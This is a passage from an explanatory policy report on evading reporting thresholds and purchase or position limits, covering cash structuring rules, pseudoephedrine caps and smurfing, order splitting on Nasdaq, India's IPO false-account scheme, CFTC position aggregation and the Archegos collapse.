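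Only one owner in the 252 cases pursued the matter to a judgment, and she won because the government missed a filing deadline.

The IRS replied, correctly, that the law does not require structured money to have an illegal source, and said the auditors were wrong to distinguish between legal and illegal sources. It also said that federal prosecutors had largely directed the cases, and that agents often seized money before interviewing owners so that nobody could move it. The auditors answered that, under the IRS's own manual, the purpose of its seizures was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and that most of these cases did not do so.

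By then the IRS had announced, in October 2014, that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, and they dropped to 22 in fiscal 2015.

The IRS also invited people whose money it had already seized to ask for it back. Fort (2018) told Congress in *Written Testimony of John D, Fort, Chief, Criminal Investigation* that the agency had sent more than 1,800 letters and received 464 petitions. It decided 208 itself and granted 174, returning about $9.9 million. The Justice Department had to decide the other 256, and the IRS recommended relief in 194 of them.

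Congress wrote the main part of the policy into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or someone structured it to conceal another crime. Owners can also demand a prompt court hearing. But the Act restricts only the IRS, and structuring lawful money to avoid a report is still an offence.

### Twenty million reports a year

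Banks and other institutions filed 12.9 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. GAO says inflation likely contributed to the increase. The threshold has been $10,000 since 1972, when that amount was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, so its real value has fallen by about 86%. If the Treasury had adjusted the threshold for inflation, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

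Inflation has gradually lowered the threshold in real terms, so someone who wants to move a given real amount without a report now needs about seven times as many deposits as in 1972. But far more ordinary businesses now cross the threshold, or come close enough to it that their deposits look suspicious. When reports name an industry, it is most often food shops, restaurants or petrol stations.

Of the more than 167 million reports filed from fiscal 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal by the end of that period. When GAO also counted access through agencies' own computer systems, it found that they accessed less than 3% of those reports in 2023. These figures could overstate how many reports are read, since an agency may download a report that nobody reads, or understate it, since an investigator may read the key details in search results without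 opening the report.

Currency transaction reports can be useful even if few are ever consulted, because investigators treat them as a directory in which to look up suspects. An estimated 91% of agencies called the reports important to investigations or prosecutions, but 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. The IRS, one of the few agencies to track results, opened only about 35 cases a year that originated from currency transaction reports.

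The reports also cost money to produce. FinCEN's estimates imply about $3.40 each, or about $71 million for a year's filings, but several banks and credit unions put their own costs at between $10 and $81 per report. Part of the cost comes from aggregating transactions. Banks complained that they had trouble identifying depositors who were not their customers and tracking cash deposited through several branches and machines. One large bank had encountered reports naming more than 750 parties. Investigators said that reports this large can lump unrelated transactions together, making the money harder to trace.

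The agencies would rather keep aggregation than have a lower threshold. An estimated 52% thought that lowering the threshold would help them, but only 16% thought it would help if aggregation also ended, and 60% thought that combination would do harm.

GAO recommended that FinCEN clarify the aggregation rules and reduce the number of reports that nobody uses, perhaps by raising the threshold or exempting more businesses. FinCEN agreed, but the IRS's criminal investigators objected that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work.

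### How much structuring goes unnoticed

Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. These reports include customers with innocent reasons for their deposits and omit structuring that no bank noticed, so the true number could be higher or lower. They also can't support a sound estimate of the share that goes undetected.

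In principle, researchers could measure how many more cash deposits fall just below $10,000 than the overall pattern of deposits would predict. But banks don't routinely report deposits below the threshold, so the government's database of currency transaction reports lacks most of the necessary data. The method would also count legitimate deposits, such as those from a shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash. And it would miss anyone who splits a large sum into varied amounts at several banks, which a single bank is least able to detect.

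The policy is hard to evaluate without a reliable figure. A fall in structuring reports could mean that fewer people are structuring, that they are hiding it better, or that banks are less inclined to report it.

### Guidance on deposits near the threshold

In October 2025, FinCEN and four other federal regulators encouraged banks to report less by stating that transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. A bank must file one only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the $10,000 reporting requirement.

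O'Donoghue's *US Treasury announces significant SARs overhaul* describes the new guidance as a major easing of the rules and contrasts it with older FinCEN guidance, which gave the example of a customer breaking $12,000 into two payments of $6,000. The two sets of guidance are compatible, because the customer in the older example splits the money to avoid a report, while the new guidance concerns deposits with no sign of that motive. The regulators also stated that they were not changing any legal requirement, and banks may still monitor for these patterns.

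The change is more likely to affect what banks do in doubtful cases. A bank that fears criticism for missing a report has reason to file one on every customer who deposits $9,500, and the Treasury wanted to stop it from spending resources this way. The TIGTA audit shows why a pattern alone is weak evidence. However, under the new approach banks may also file fewer reports on people who are structuring, and investigators can often see activity at several banks only by combining such reports.

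### Lower thresholds at the border

While easing the demands on banks, FinCEN has sharply lowered the threshold for some other businesses near the Mexican border. It did so through geographic targeting orders, which can impose extra reporting in a named area for up to 180 days at a time. The first recent order, in March 2025, required money services businesses such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges to report cash transactions of $200 or more. FinCEN raised the figure to $1,000 that September.

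FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) renewed the $1,000 threshold in March for parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas. Courts had already barred the government from applying the original order to certain Texas businesses and to all businesses in the two Californian counties it covered, so these remained exempt. According to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026), the latest version covers businesses in eight counties in Texas and New Mexico and runs until 1 March 2027.

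FinCEN says it aims to find drug cartels' money. Yet the March 2026 order lowered the reporting threshold without lowering the $10,000 level at which businesses must add transactions together. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the example of a customer who, in a single sale, cashes a $950 cheque and exchanges $950 in foreign currency. The business does not have to file a report, even though the two transactions total $1,900 and the same clerk handles both.

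This is close to the combination that most police agencies had told GAO they did not want, though it spares small businesses from tracking every customer's running total. To catch people who split their transactions, FinCEN relies on the structuring offence, which also covers attempts to evade these orders, and encourages businesses to file suspicious activity reports voluntarily. The order should therefore reveal more about people who make mid-sized cash transactions in the ordinary way than about people trying to avoid notice.

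### Proposals to raise the national threshold

Nationally, two bills would raise the $10,000 threshold to $30,000 and require the Treasury to adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The House Financial Services Committee approved the House version by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA-supported reg relief bills advance* (2026).

In June, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to FinCEN that it was "deeply disappointed" that a proposed rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes did not change the thresholds. In July, FinCEN's director replied to similar complaints that the matter was under discussion at the highest levels of the Treasury (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was talking of higher thresholds that would also depend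 on how long a bank had known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

An estimated 76% of police agencies told GAO that a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. But it would save banks a great deal of work, since even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in fiscal 2023 by 65%.

If the reporting threshold were raised to $30,000, someone who wanted to deposit $90,000 without a report would need about a third as many deposits as now, so bank staff would have fewer chances to notice. But few corner shops take in nearly $30,000 of cash at a time, so a run of deposits just below the new threshold would be rarer among honest customers, and therefore better evidence of structuring, than a run just below $10,000 is today.

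## Purchase limits on cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines, is also the main ingredient in home-made methamphetamine. In most American states, a pharmacy checks each buyer's ID and a purchase record shared with other pharmacies, so a buyer who has reached the limit at one pharmacy can't get more at another. American banks, by contrast, can't see what a customer deposits at other banks.

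According to Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015), a review for a body that drafts model drug laws, a federal rule from 2000 limited only single sales, to 9 grams each, so a customer could come back and buy another 9. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 replaced this with limits per customer. A shop may sell one person at most 3.6 grams a day, and that person may buy at most 9 grams a month across all purchases. Shops must also keep the medicine out of customers' reach, check each buyer's identity and log every sale.

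### How the shared record blocks a sale

At first many shops kept these logs on paper, and police had to go from shop to shop to compare them. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) describes the electronic systems that replaced them. The largest is the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which the medicine's manufacturers pay for. Before completing a sale, the clerk enters the buyer's details and the amount. The system checks for earlier purchases under that identity in any participating state, and signals the clerk to refuse the sale if it would exceed a limit. A clerk who feels threatened can override the refusal.

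In 2011, the system blocked 435,406 attempted purchases in 11 states, about 2.7% of all attempts, and allowed 15,479,147. This percentage doesn't measure how much medicine the system kept from illegal labs, because some of the blocked buyers were under age or had drug convictions, and others had probably just lost track of what they had bought for their families. It also leaves out anyone who knew the limit and stopped at it.

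Officers in Indiana and Tennessee also told GAO that they find it harder to identify people who buy for labs since their states switched to blocking sales. The earlier systems recorded sales without stopping them, so a person who went over the limit had committed an offence, which gave officers a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. The records are still useful once police have a suspect. A Tennessee task force set an alert on one known individual, received an email when that person next bought the medicine, and found that the person had sold it to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi.

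### What a nominee's allowance was worth

The shared record shows who bought each box but not who ended up with it. One person can therefore recruit others to each buy the legal amount and hand it over. Police call this "smurfing". GAO found that it ranged from drug users asking relatives to buy for them to organised groups selling through brokers to large Mexican-run labs in California. Recruits included students, homeless people and the elderly.

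Based on GAO's figures, a nominee's unused monthly allowance was worth roughly $106 to $430 in resale profit, to be split between the nominee and whoever organised the buying. The average box sold in 2011 contained about 1.95 grams, so the monthly limit of 9 grams is about 4.6 boxes. A box that cost $7 or less could be resold for $30 to $100, a profit of $23 to $93. Because of the daily limit, buying the full allowance took at least three days.

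By the break-even arithmetic, recruiting a nominee is profitable if the person costs less than this amount, including the risk of getting caught. A checked identity document is much harder to get than the 26-cent phone verification that many websites accept, but the allowance attached to it is also worth far more. Most people don't buy pseudoephedrine in most months, so many allowances go unused. The estimate is approximate because the resale prices vary widely and may be for boxes of a different size.

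Some buyers used false IDs to get round the limit. In 2012, after a routine traffic stop, Tennessee police uncovered a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams. The system had blocked only one of their purchases, for 2.4 grams. Eight people buying the maximum under their own names for nine months could have bought 648 grams, almost as much. The false IDs may therefore have done more to keep the buyers' names out of the record than to increase the total.

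Purchases under false names also make the record less reliable as evidence. According to the advisory board of a national police initiative, prosecutors had come to prefer eyewitnesses and surveillance to database entries because so many of the names were false. People GAO interviewed stressed that these investigations took a lot of time.

### Lab incidents under the caps

To see whether tracking reduced the number of labs, GAO used the Drug Enforcement Administration's counts of "lab incidents" from 2002 to 2011, which cover finds of labs, dump sites, chemicals and equipment. It also obtained sales data from the company that runs NPLEx's software and interviewed officials in four states that tracked sales electronically (Iowa, Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee) and two that required a prescription (Oregon and Mississippi). GAO chose these states deliberately, so the interviews do not represent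 the whole country.

| Place | State rule | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | | 24,155 | 17,866 | 6,951 | 15,314 | 13,530 |
| Kentucky | tracking from 2008 | 622 | 616 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | tracking from 2006 | 914 | 329 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | tracking from 2006 | 2,369 | 1,751 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Oregon | prescription from July 2006 | 632 | 232 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
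| Washington | tracking from October 2011 | 962 | 547 | 240 | 46 | 33 |
| Mississippi | prescription from July 2010 | 561 | 359 | 182 | 937 | 321 |
| Alabama | tracking from 2011 | 803 | 529 | 249 | 719 | 293 |

National incidents fell by 71% between 2004 and 2007. Officials at every level of government credited most of the drop to the new state and federal sales restrictions, so the caps probably worked for a while. Incidents then more than doubled by 2010.

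Officials blamed nominees and a shift to very small labs, which each needed less of the medicine. The two are connected, because a producer who needs less can manage with a few relatives' allowances. Mexico's restrictions on pseudoephedrine imports in 2008 and 2009 may also have contributed. *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2015) says American labs became busier because of these restrictions. GAO's data can't show how much of the increase each factor caused.

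GAO concluded that tracking had not reduced lab incidents. In the three states that had tracked sales longest, incidents rose between 3.6-fold and 7.7-fold from 2007 to 2010, compared with 2.2-fold nationally. The larger increases don't show that tracking made the problem worse, because states with a growing problem had more reason to adopt tracking, and tracking may have helped police find labs.

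The trend in these three states is also not a clean test of linked blocking. Tennessee did not join NPLEx until January 2012, and Oklahoma ran a separate system. That leaves Kentucky, where incidents quadrupled between 2008 and 2011, but nobody knows how many there would have been without tracking. The argument that nominees defeated the system depends more on what police investigations found in every region of the country than on this trend.

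### Requiring a prescription

Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for every purchase. Both states let prescribers decide how much a patient needed rather than setting a maximum, and pharmacies entered each prescription in a state database. A nominee therefore had to convince a prescriber as well as show an ID, although a phone call was sometimes enough to get the prescription.

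Requiring a prescription seems to have been a much greater obstacle. Police in both states told GAO they knew of no lab supplied through forged prescriptions, improper prescribing or patients who went from doctor to doctor. In Missouri, where 63 cities and counties had adopted the same rule, investigators in one county found prescribed pseudoephedrine at three or more labs, but no sign that anyone had obtained it improperly.

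Honest patients faced the same obstacle. In Mississippi, sales fell from about 749,000 packages in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, excluding Walmart's. Some of the lost sales would have gone to labs, and the rest to people who instead switched to another remedy, went without, or bought the medicine in another state.

Many people did cross state lines to buy the medicine. By July 2012, shops in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee had recorded over 172,000 purchases by people with Mississippi IDs. People with Oregon IDs made more than 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states in less than 11 months. Whenever Oregon police could trace the medicine found at a lab, it had come from another state. NPLEx could enforce the ordinary limits on these buyers in the states that used it, but it did not enforce their home states' prescription requirements. Arkansas and Alabama later passed laws requiring Mississippi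 residents to show a prescription.

### Did the prescription rules reduce the number of labs?

Oregon's incidents fell from 632 in 2004 to 11 in 2011. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the prescription rule, GAO compared Oregon with states that had not adopted one. It subtracted the change in those states' average rate of incidents after 2006 from the change in Oregon's (a difference-in-differences estimate), adjusting for differences in population, policing, drug arrests, distance from Mexico and other factors. GAO estimated that the rule caused a 97.4% fall.

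GAO checked this by comparing Oregon with a "synthetic" Oregon, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the rule. The comparison also showed a reduction, and GAO found no similar reduction when it treated Washington, Idaho or Nevada as if they had adopted the rule. But the synthetic Oregon matched the real one poorly in the earlier years, so GAO did not use it to estimate the size of the effect.

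The 97.4% estimate is hard to believe. Oregon's incidents had already dropped by 63% in 2005, the year before the rule took effect, and comparing averages before and after the rule can make a decline already under way look like an effect of the rule. In Washington, where the medicine stayed available without a prescription, incidents fell by 92% from 2005 to 2010, compared with 91% in Oregon.

*Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only* (Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues, 2012) examined monthly meth lab seizures from 2000 to early 2011 and found no significant effect from Oregon's prescription-only rule. Seizures there had fallen almost to their lowest level months before the rule began, so it had little left to reduce. *Reason* magazine reports that a study for Oregon's Cascade Policy Institute also found that most of the decline came before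 the rule.

Mississippi is a better test because its labs were multiplying when the rule took effect, but its annual totals are still misleading. Reported incidents fell by 66% in 2011, but also by 59% in Alabama, 63% in Arkansas and 68% in Louisiana. A change in reporting probably explains much of this. The Drug Enforcement Administration paid to clean up labs that local police reported, but it had no money for this from February to October 2011, so police had one less reason to report labs. Reported incidents fell by 58% that year even in Georgia, which had neither statewide tracking nor a prescription rule.

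The best evidence that Mississippi's rule worked comes from the monthly study, which largely avoids this problem because its data end in early 2011. It found that the rule was associated with a drop of 28.9 seizures a month, or about 50%, with no comparable fall in nearby states.

Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found a larger effect when they compared Mississippi with a synthetic version of the state. Police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi in the two years after the change, 77% fewer than the 3,403 estimated for the synthetic state. When the researchers repeated the analysis for every other state in the comparison, as if each had adopted the rule, none showed as large a fall.

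However, their synthetic state consisted mostly of Tennessee, Missouri, Kentucky and the District of Columbia. Reported incidents rose in all three states in 2011, while they fell in most of Mississippi's neighbours. If the loss of cleanup money reduced reporting in Mississippi but not in the comparison states, the 77% figure is too high. The figure also depends on how hard police looked for labs, as the researchers acknowledge.

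Carnevale Associates are more sceptical and call the link between the prescription rules and the decline in labs "spurious". They note that incidents also fell in neighbouring states and that imported methamphetamine could have replaced what local labs made. Their argument is strong in Oregon's case but weaker in Mississippi's, because the review did no statistical tests and relied on annual counts, which can't show whether incidents fell there sooner than in nearby states.

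Mississippi's rule may have halved the number of small labs, but it did not make methamphetamine scarce. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on the price of the drug, about 80% of which came from Mexico. The main benefit was fewer fires, injuries and contaminated homes. Sheriff Eddie Hawkins, who helped write the Mississippi law, told The Commercial Dispatch that it was always meant to close labs and had succeeded (*Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine*, 2022).

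### After the repeals

Both states dropped the prescription requirement on 1 January 2022 and went back to caps with electronic tracking. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association (2021), the manufacturers' trade body, welcomed Oregon's decision as a major victory for consumers and noted that 37 other states already used the tracking system. Its members pay for that system and sell more medicine when customers don't need a prescription.

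Oregon adopted the federal monthly limit of 9 grams, but the Mississippi Legislature's *S. B. No. 2119* (2022) allows each person only 7.2 grams in any 30 days, so a nominee there can buy a fifth less. People who need more can still see a doctor, since prescribed pseudoephedrine does not count towards the limit, according to the Mississippi Board of Pharmacy (2025). This exemption lets a state tighten a cap without cutting off the few honest people who need to exceed it.

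There is no sign that labs came back in large numbers. They had almost disappeared before the repeals. Carnevale Associates counted seven incidents in Oregon and two in Mississippi in 2014. The Office of National Drug Control Policy's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas 2022 Efforts to Stop Methamphetamine Trafficking* reports that federally funded regional task forces seized 50 labs across the country in 2022, a record low, down from 5,000 in 2012. A local increase could be too small to show in this national figure, which also excludes labs that only local police found.

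The low number also doesn't show that caps and tracking now stop nominees. Mexican groups supply most of the methamphetamine in the United States, which is cheap and highly pure, and Oregon-Idaho HIDTA's *2024 Threat Assessment* (2023) names two Mexican cartels as the main sources in that region. When the finished drug is cheap, few people have a reason to pay $30 or more for a box of cold medicine, so a nominee's unused allowance is probably worth much less than in 2012.

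## Order and position limits in financial markets

A pension fund that wants to buy 50,000 shares rarely orders them all at once. Suppose sellers are offering 10,000 shares at $20.00, another 10,000 at $20.05, and so on up to $20.20. A single order for 50,000 takes all five lots at an average of $20.10. If the fund instead buys 10,000 at a time, waiting after each purchase for new sellers to appear at $20.00, it saves $5,000. The price may rise for other reasons while the fund waits, so brokers use software to decide how fast to trade.

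Splitting an order is legal and routine, so market rules forbid it only for certain purposes. A December 2025 Federal Register notice about a Nasdaq rule for options orders defines "unbundling" as splitting an order for a purpose other than best execution. It lists inflating commissions, distorting trade data and evading maximum order sizes as past examples.

Payments can also encourage splitting. American exchanges share the income from selling price data, and the formula for dividing it once depended partly on how many trades each exchange reported. Some exchanges passed part of this income on to the firms that sent them orders, so ten trades of 100 shares could earn a firm more than one trade of 1,000. According to NASD's *SEC Approves New Rule 3380, Order Entry and Execution Practices*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed the formula to reflect quotes as well as trades.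 NASD, then the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, also banned splitting orders to increase these payments. The ban, as proposed, covers splitting for the "primary purpose" of maximising a payment, so an investigator has to show why someone split an order.

### Nasdaq's small-order system

In 1984 NASD, which ran the Nasdaq market, launched the Small Order Execution System (SOES) to fill small customers' orders automatically at the best available price. Each order traded against a market maker, a dealer who posts prices at which it will buy and sell. NASD's *Notice To Members 88-43* (1988) made the system compulsory for market makers in Nasdaq's main stocks, as part of the response to the crash of October 1987. The maximum order was 200, 500 or 1,000 shares, depending on the stock.

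The cap protected market makers who were slow to change their prices. Suppose good news makes a share worth 25 cents more than a market maker is asking for it. A customer who buys 1,000 shares at the old price costs the market maker $250. But market makers had to trade at least five times the maximum order size, so five quick orders could cost $1,250. NASD's *SEC Approves Rules to Curb SOES Abuse* describes traders who sent one maximum-size order after another to a market maker whose price had not moved when most others had.

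The rules already forbade dividing an order that was too large for the system. However, some customers and brokers who controlled several accounts placed a maximum-size order for each at the same moment. NASD's *Notice To Members 88-61* therefore treated all orders based on "a single investment decision" as one order if the same person controlled the accounts. A person controlled an account if it was their own, or if they had discretion or a power of attorney to trade in it. The notice also treated brokers' staff as controlling the accounts of their immediate family, including in-laws.

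The cap applied to each trading decision, so a customer who bought 1,000 shares and then separately decided to buy another 1,000 had complied. Because NASD could not see when customers made their decisions, it presumed that trades within any five minutes, in accounts under the same control, came from a single decision.

NASD also tried to keep professionals out of SOES. The 1988 notice excluded brokers' staff who had access to a SOES terminal, and their families, and the SEC approved further restrictions on professional traders in 1991. NASD's *Notice To Members 94-1* set a lower limit of 500 shares for everyone, professional or not. This avoided arguments over who was a professional, but an ordinary customer with 800 shares to sell now had to use another system or have a broker negotiate by telephone.

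By 1999 the limit was again as high as 1,000 shares for some stocks, and Nasdaq dropped the five-minute presumption. NASD's *Notice to Members 99-21* (1999) explains that the SEC had objected to the lack of guidance on how to rebut it. Without that guidance, a trader who had made two separate decisions within five minutes had no obvious way to prove it.

The ban on splitting remained. Breaking a 5,000-share order into five orders of 1,000 was still an offence, as was sending 1,000 shares through SOES and the other 4,000 through another Nasdaq system. But without the presumption, investigators needed other evidence that the orders were parts of one larger order.

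Nasdaq could more easily give up the presumption because market makers no longer had to quote a minimum number of shares. A market maker worried about fast traders could offer fewer shares at a time, which limited its loss at any one price however many accounts the orders came from.

### India's false applicants

Indian rules reserved part of each public offering for small investors, meaning people who applied for no more than 100,000 rupees' worth of shares, or 50,000 under an earlier limit. When a company first sells its shares to the public, demand often exceeds supply and the price rises on the first day of trading. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) found that, between 2003 and 2005, a few operators used tens of thousands of accounts in false or borrowed names to take shares from the small-investor quota.

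SEBI's *Order In the matter of Yes Bank Ltd* (2005) shows how much an applicant could gain by splitting across accounts. One applicant asked for 1,050 shares in her own name, which entitled her to at most 150. She then received 150 shares from each of 6,315 other accounts, a total of 947,250. Of those accounts, 6,221 had the same address.

She could not have obtained that many shares under one name. Large individual investors had a separate category, where people applied for almost 44 times the number of shares available, compared with about ten times in the small investors' category. If the company had divided the large investors' shares in proportion to applications, she would have had to apply for about 41 million shares to get 947,250, but the category had only 17.5 million.

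Five associates sold most of the shares for an average of 61.40 rupees each, against an issue price of 45. At those prices, each extra account produced a gain of 2,460 rupees (about $55) before financing and other costs. The same accounts could also be used in later offerings, so the setup cost might be spread over several.

SEBI's *In the matter of investigation into initial Public Offerings* (2006) reports that 24 operators backed by 82 financiers used 58,938 accounts across 21 offerings and made about 1.19 billion rupees in total (roughly $26 million), or some 20,000 rupees per account. SEBI calculated the gains from the closing price on the first day of trading, whether or not the shares had been sold by then.

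A committee under a retired Supreme Court judge, D. P. Wadhwa, later examined who had lost out. It excluded accounts linked to two firms that SEBI no longer considered operators, and put the gains at about 957 million rupees. According to its *Report of the Committee on reallocation of shares*, the false accounts' share of the small investors' quota ranged from 0.63% for the airline Jet Airways to 28.85% for the software company FCS.

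In the share offering of IDFC, an infrastructure lender, 53,700 false accounts took about 10% of the quota. Applicants for the smallest lots had a 19% chance of receiving shares, which the committee thought might have been 23% or 24% without the false applications. Each honest applicant therefore lost too little to notice, even though the total loss was large.

The fraud was discovered because the perpetrators had to gather the shares before selling them in bulk. The Bombay Stock Exchange noticed that someone who was not among the 100 largest recipients of Yes Bank shares had transferred 931,600 of them the day before trading began. SEBI then looked for recipients of transfers from at least 500 accounts, so the totals leave out anyone who ran the same scheme with 50 or 100.

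### Who should have checked the accounts

Opening a share account in India required proof of identity and address, but the checks depended on brokerage firms and banks that had reasons to want more customers. Some also lent money to the false applicants. One firm, Karvy, held 84% of the false accounts. SEBI's *Order in the matter of IDFC Ltd* argues that thousands of accounts opened on the same day at the same branch should have alerted the firms.

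Two central depositories, which keep India's electronic share records, were supposed to inspect these firms but usually examined fewer than one account in a thousand. At one depository, around half of the newly opened accounts it inspected had errors, and in some inspections all of them did. Yet firms that skipped the checks risked little, because they could avoid a penalty by correcting the errors afterwards, and that depository's disciplinary committee had never met.

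SEBI began by banning the suspected operators and financiers from the market. The later sanctions were harder to sustain:

| Date | SEBI's action | What happened on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | Ordered both depositories and eight firms to give up 1.16 billion rupees | Tribunal set the order aside in November 2007 and sent it back to SEBI |
| February 2011 | Ordered six members of one family group to give up 361 million rupees, including interest | Tribunal sent the case of two of them back in October 2014 |
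| May 2011 | Fined the same two people 200 million and 250 million rupees | Tribunal upheld the findings in November 2012 but cut the fines to 20 million each |

Business Standard's *IPO scam* reports that the 2011 order also barred the six from the market for three months, and for nine more years if they did not pay. According to SEBI's *In the Matter of IPO Irregularities* (2011), they had made 165 million rupees for themselves and helped financiers and others make another 286 million. SEBI's *In the matter of IPO irregularities* (2016) shows that the regulator was still rehearing part of the case more than ten years after the Yes Bank offering.

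Compensation also took a long time. SEBI identified 1.36 million people who had lost out and paid them in 2010, 2015 and 2023. The figures in a SEBI press release (2023) add up to 562 million rupees, about 59% of the gains the committee had estimated. After the third payment, 142,836 people had still received only part of what they were owed.

The main reform gave each investor one number across the whole market. SEBI's *Permanent Account Number (PAN) to be the sole identification number* (2007) required everyone who traded securities to use their income-tax number from 2 July 2007, however small the transaction. Firms had to inspect the original tax card and check it against the tax department's website. A minister told parliament, in Lok Sabha's *Rules for Demat Account* (2007), that the requirement was a response to people opening multiple share accounts.

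Finding duplicate applications previously meant comparing names, ages, addresses, fathers' or husbands' names and signatures. Even after the reform, some companies accepted applications without a tax number while others rejected them. SEBI's *Simplification and Uniformity in the Process of Weeding Out/ Rejection of Applications* proposed in 2009 rejecting any application whose tax number was missing or did not match the depository's records.

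Requiring a tax number works well against invented applicants, who made up most of this case as far as SEBI could tell, but much less well against nominees, whose tax numbers are genuine.

### Adding up futures positions

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. American rules limit how many such contracts a speculator may hold in certain commodities, partly to stop anyone from buying up so much that other traders have to pay whatever price the holder demands. These limits apply to everything a speculator holds, including contracts bought earlier, so spreading purchases over several weeks does not avoid them.

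Using several accounts does not help either if the regulator knows who is behind them. The CFTC, which regulates these markets, has three tests for adding positions together. They cover accounts whose trading a person controls, accounts in which the person owns 10% or more, and the positions of anyone with whom the person has an express or implied agreement to act. If the limit is 1,000 contracts and no exemption applies, the tests work like this:

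| Situation | Total that counts | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One manager controls three funds with 400 contracts each | 1,200 | no |
| A company holds 600 and owns 10% of a firm that holds 500 | 1,100 | no |
| Two traders with 600 each have agreed to act together | 1,200 | no |
| Two traders with 600 each act independently | 600 each | yes |

In the second row, the company has to count all 500 of the firm's contracts, although it owns only a tenth of the firm. Another investor with 10% would also have to count the same 500. Ownership is easier to check than control, but the ownership test covers many people who have no say in the trading. CME Group's *Position Limits* applies the same ownership and control tests to accountability levels, at which an exchange can ask a trader to explain a position without having to block it.

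The exemptions in eCFR's *Limits on Positions* mostly cover ownership that gives no control. An owner need not count a firm's positions if neither knows the other's trading decisions, they use independently developed trading systems, they do not share the staff who control trading, and they have written procedures to maintain this separation. Separate exemptions cover client accounts traded by independent managers and many passive investors in funds. Genuine hedgers, such as a grain company guarding against a fall in prices, can get an exemption from the limit itself.

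The CFTC considers a company aware of the activities of a firm it partly owns if the company can in effect control the firm or regularly sees the relevant information. This prevents the company from avoiding the rule by choosing not to read reports it already receives.

An investor could get around the ownership test by taking a 9% stake in each of several funds that follow the same strategy. The CFTC's rule therefore requires people to add up their positions in accounts or funds with "substantially identical trading strategies", even if an exemption would otherwise apply. But an investor may not know how similar the funds' strategies are, and the managers have good reasons not to disclose them.

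In 2017 CFTC staff agreed not to enforce parts of the aggregation rule for a limited time, and they have extended this relief repeatedly, most recently in July 2025 (FindKnowDo, *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements*, 2025). Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) explains that investors who meet the conditions need to add up positions from identical strategies only if they are wilfully evading the limits. Like Nasdaq, the regulator started with a broad test that it could apply without knowing a trader's intent, and later came to rely on proof of intent.

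The relief also saves honest firms a lot of paperwork. A firm has to explain why its accounts should count separately only if the CFTC or an exchange asks, and then only for the accounts in question. But officials may not learn about a doubtful claim unless they already suspect it.

An exchange can add up the futures on its own books, but it usually has no complete record of a trader's swaps, which are private contracts that can give much the same exposure as futures. Federal limits have covered equivalent swaps since January 2023. FIA's *Beyond the Limit* (2026), a presentation from the futures industry's trade body, notes that the CFTC promised to reconsider whether exchanges could enforce the limits on swaps and has announced nothing since.

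### One number for a large trader

Until 2011 the SEC had no simple way to follow one large trader across several brokers. It could ask each broker for records, but the same investor might appear under a different account name at each one.

Rule 13h-1, which the SEC adopted in 2011, requires large traders to register with the agency, which assigns each of them an identification number. The rule covers anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. Traders give the number to every broker they use, and the brokers attach it to their records. To reconstruct a particular day's trading, the SEC can ask the brokers for those records and combine them.

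The rule sets a reporting threshold, not a limit on trading, and traders must add up their own trades. Someone who trades $3 million a day at each of ten brokers is well over the threshold, but no single broker can see this, just as no single bank can see the total when someone deposits cash at several. Brokers must watch for customers who seem to have avoided registering, and traders may not divide their accounts to stay under the threshold.

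### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, which managed the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021. Its collapse showed how much exposure one investor could build up without anyone else seeing the total. Archegos's swaps with several banks paid it when certain shares rose and cost it money when those shares fell. The banks usually bought the shares to offset their own risk, so the shares appeared under the banks' names.

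Archegos spread its swaps across several banks without using false identities. Each bank knew it was dealing with Archegos and set its own limits, but could not see the firm's swaps at the other banks. American prosecutors said the total reached about $160 billion, against some $35 billion of Archegos's own money. When the prices of a few of the underlying shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and several banks tried to sell the same shares at once. The banks lost more than $10 billion between them, over half of it at Credit Suisse.

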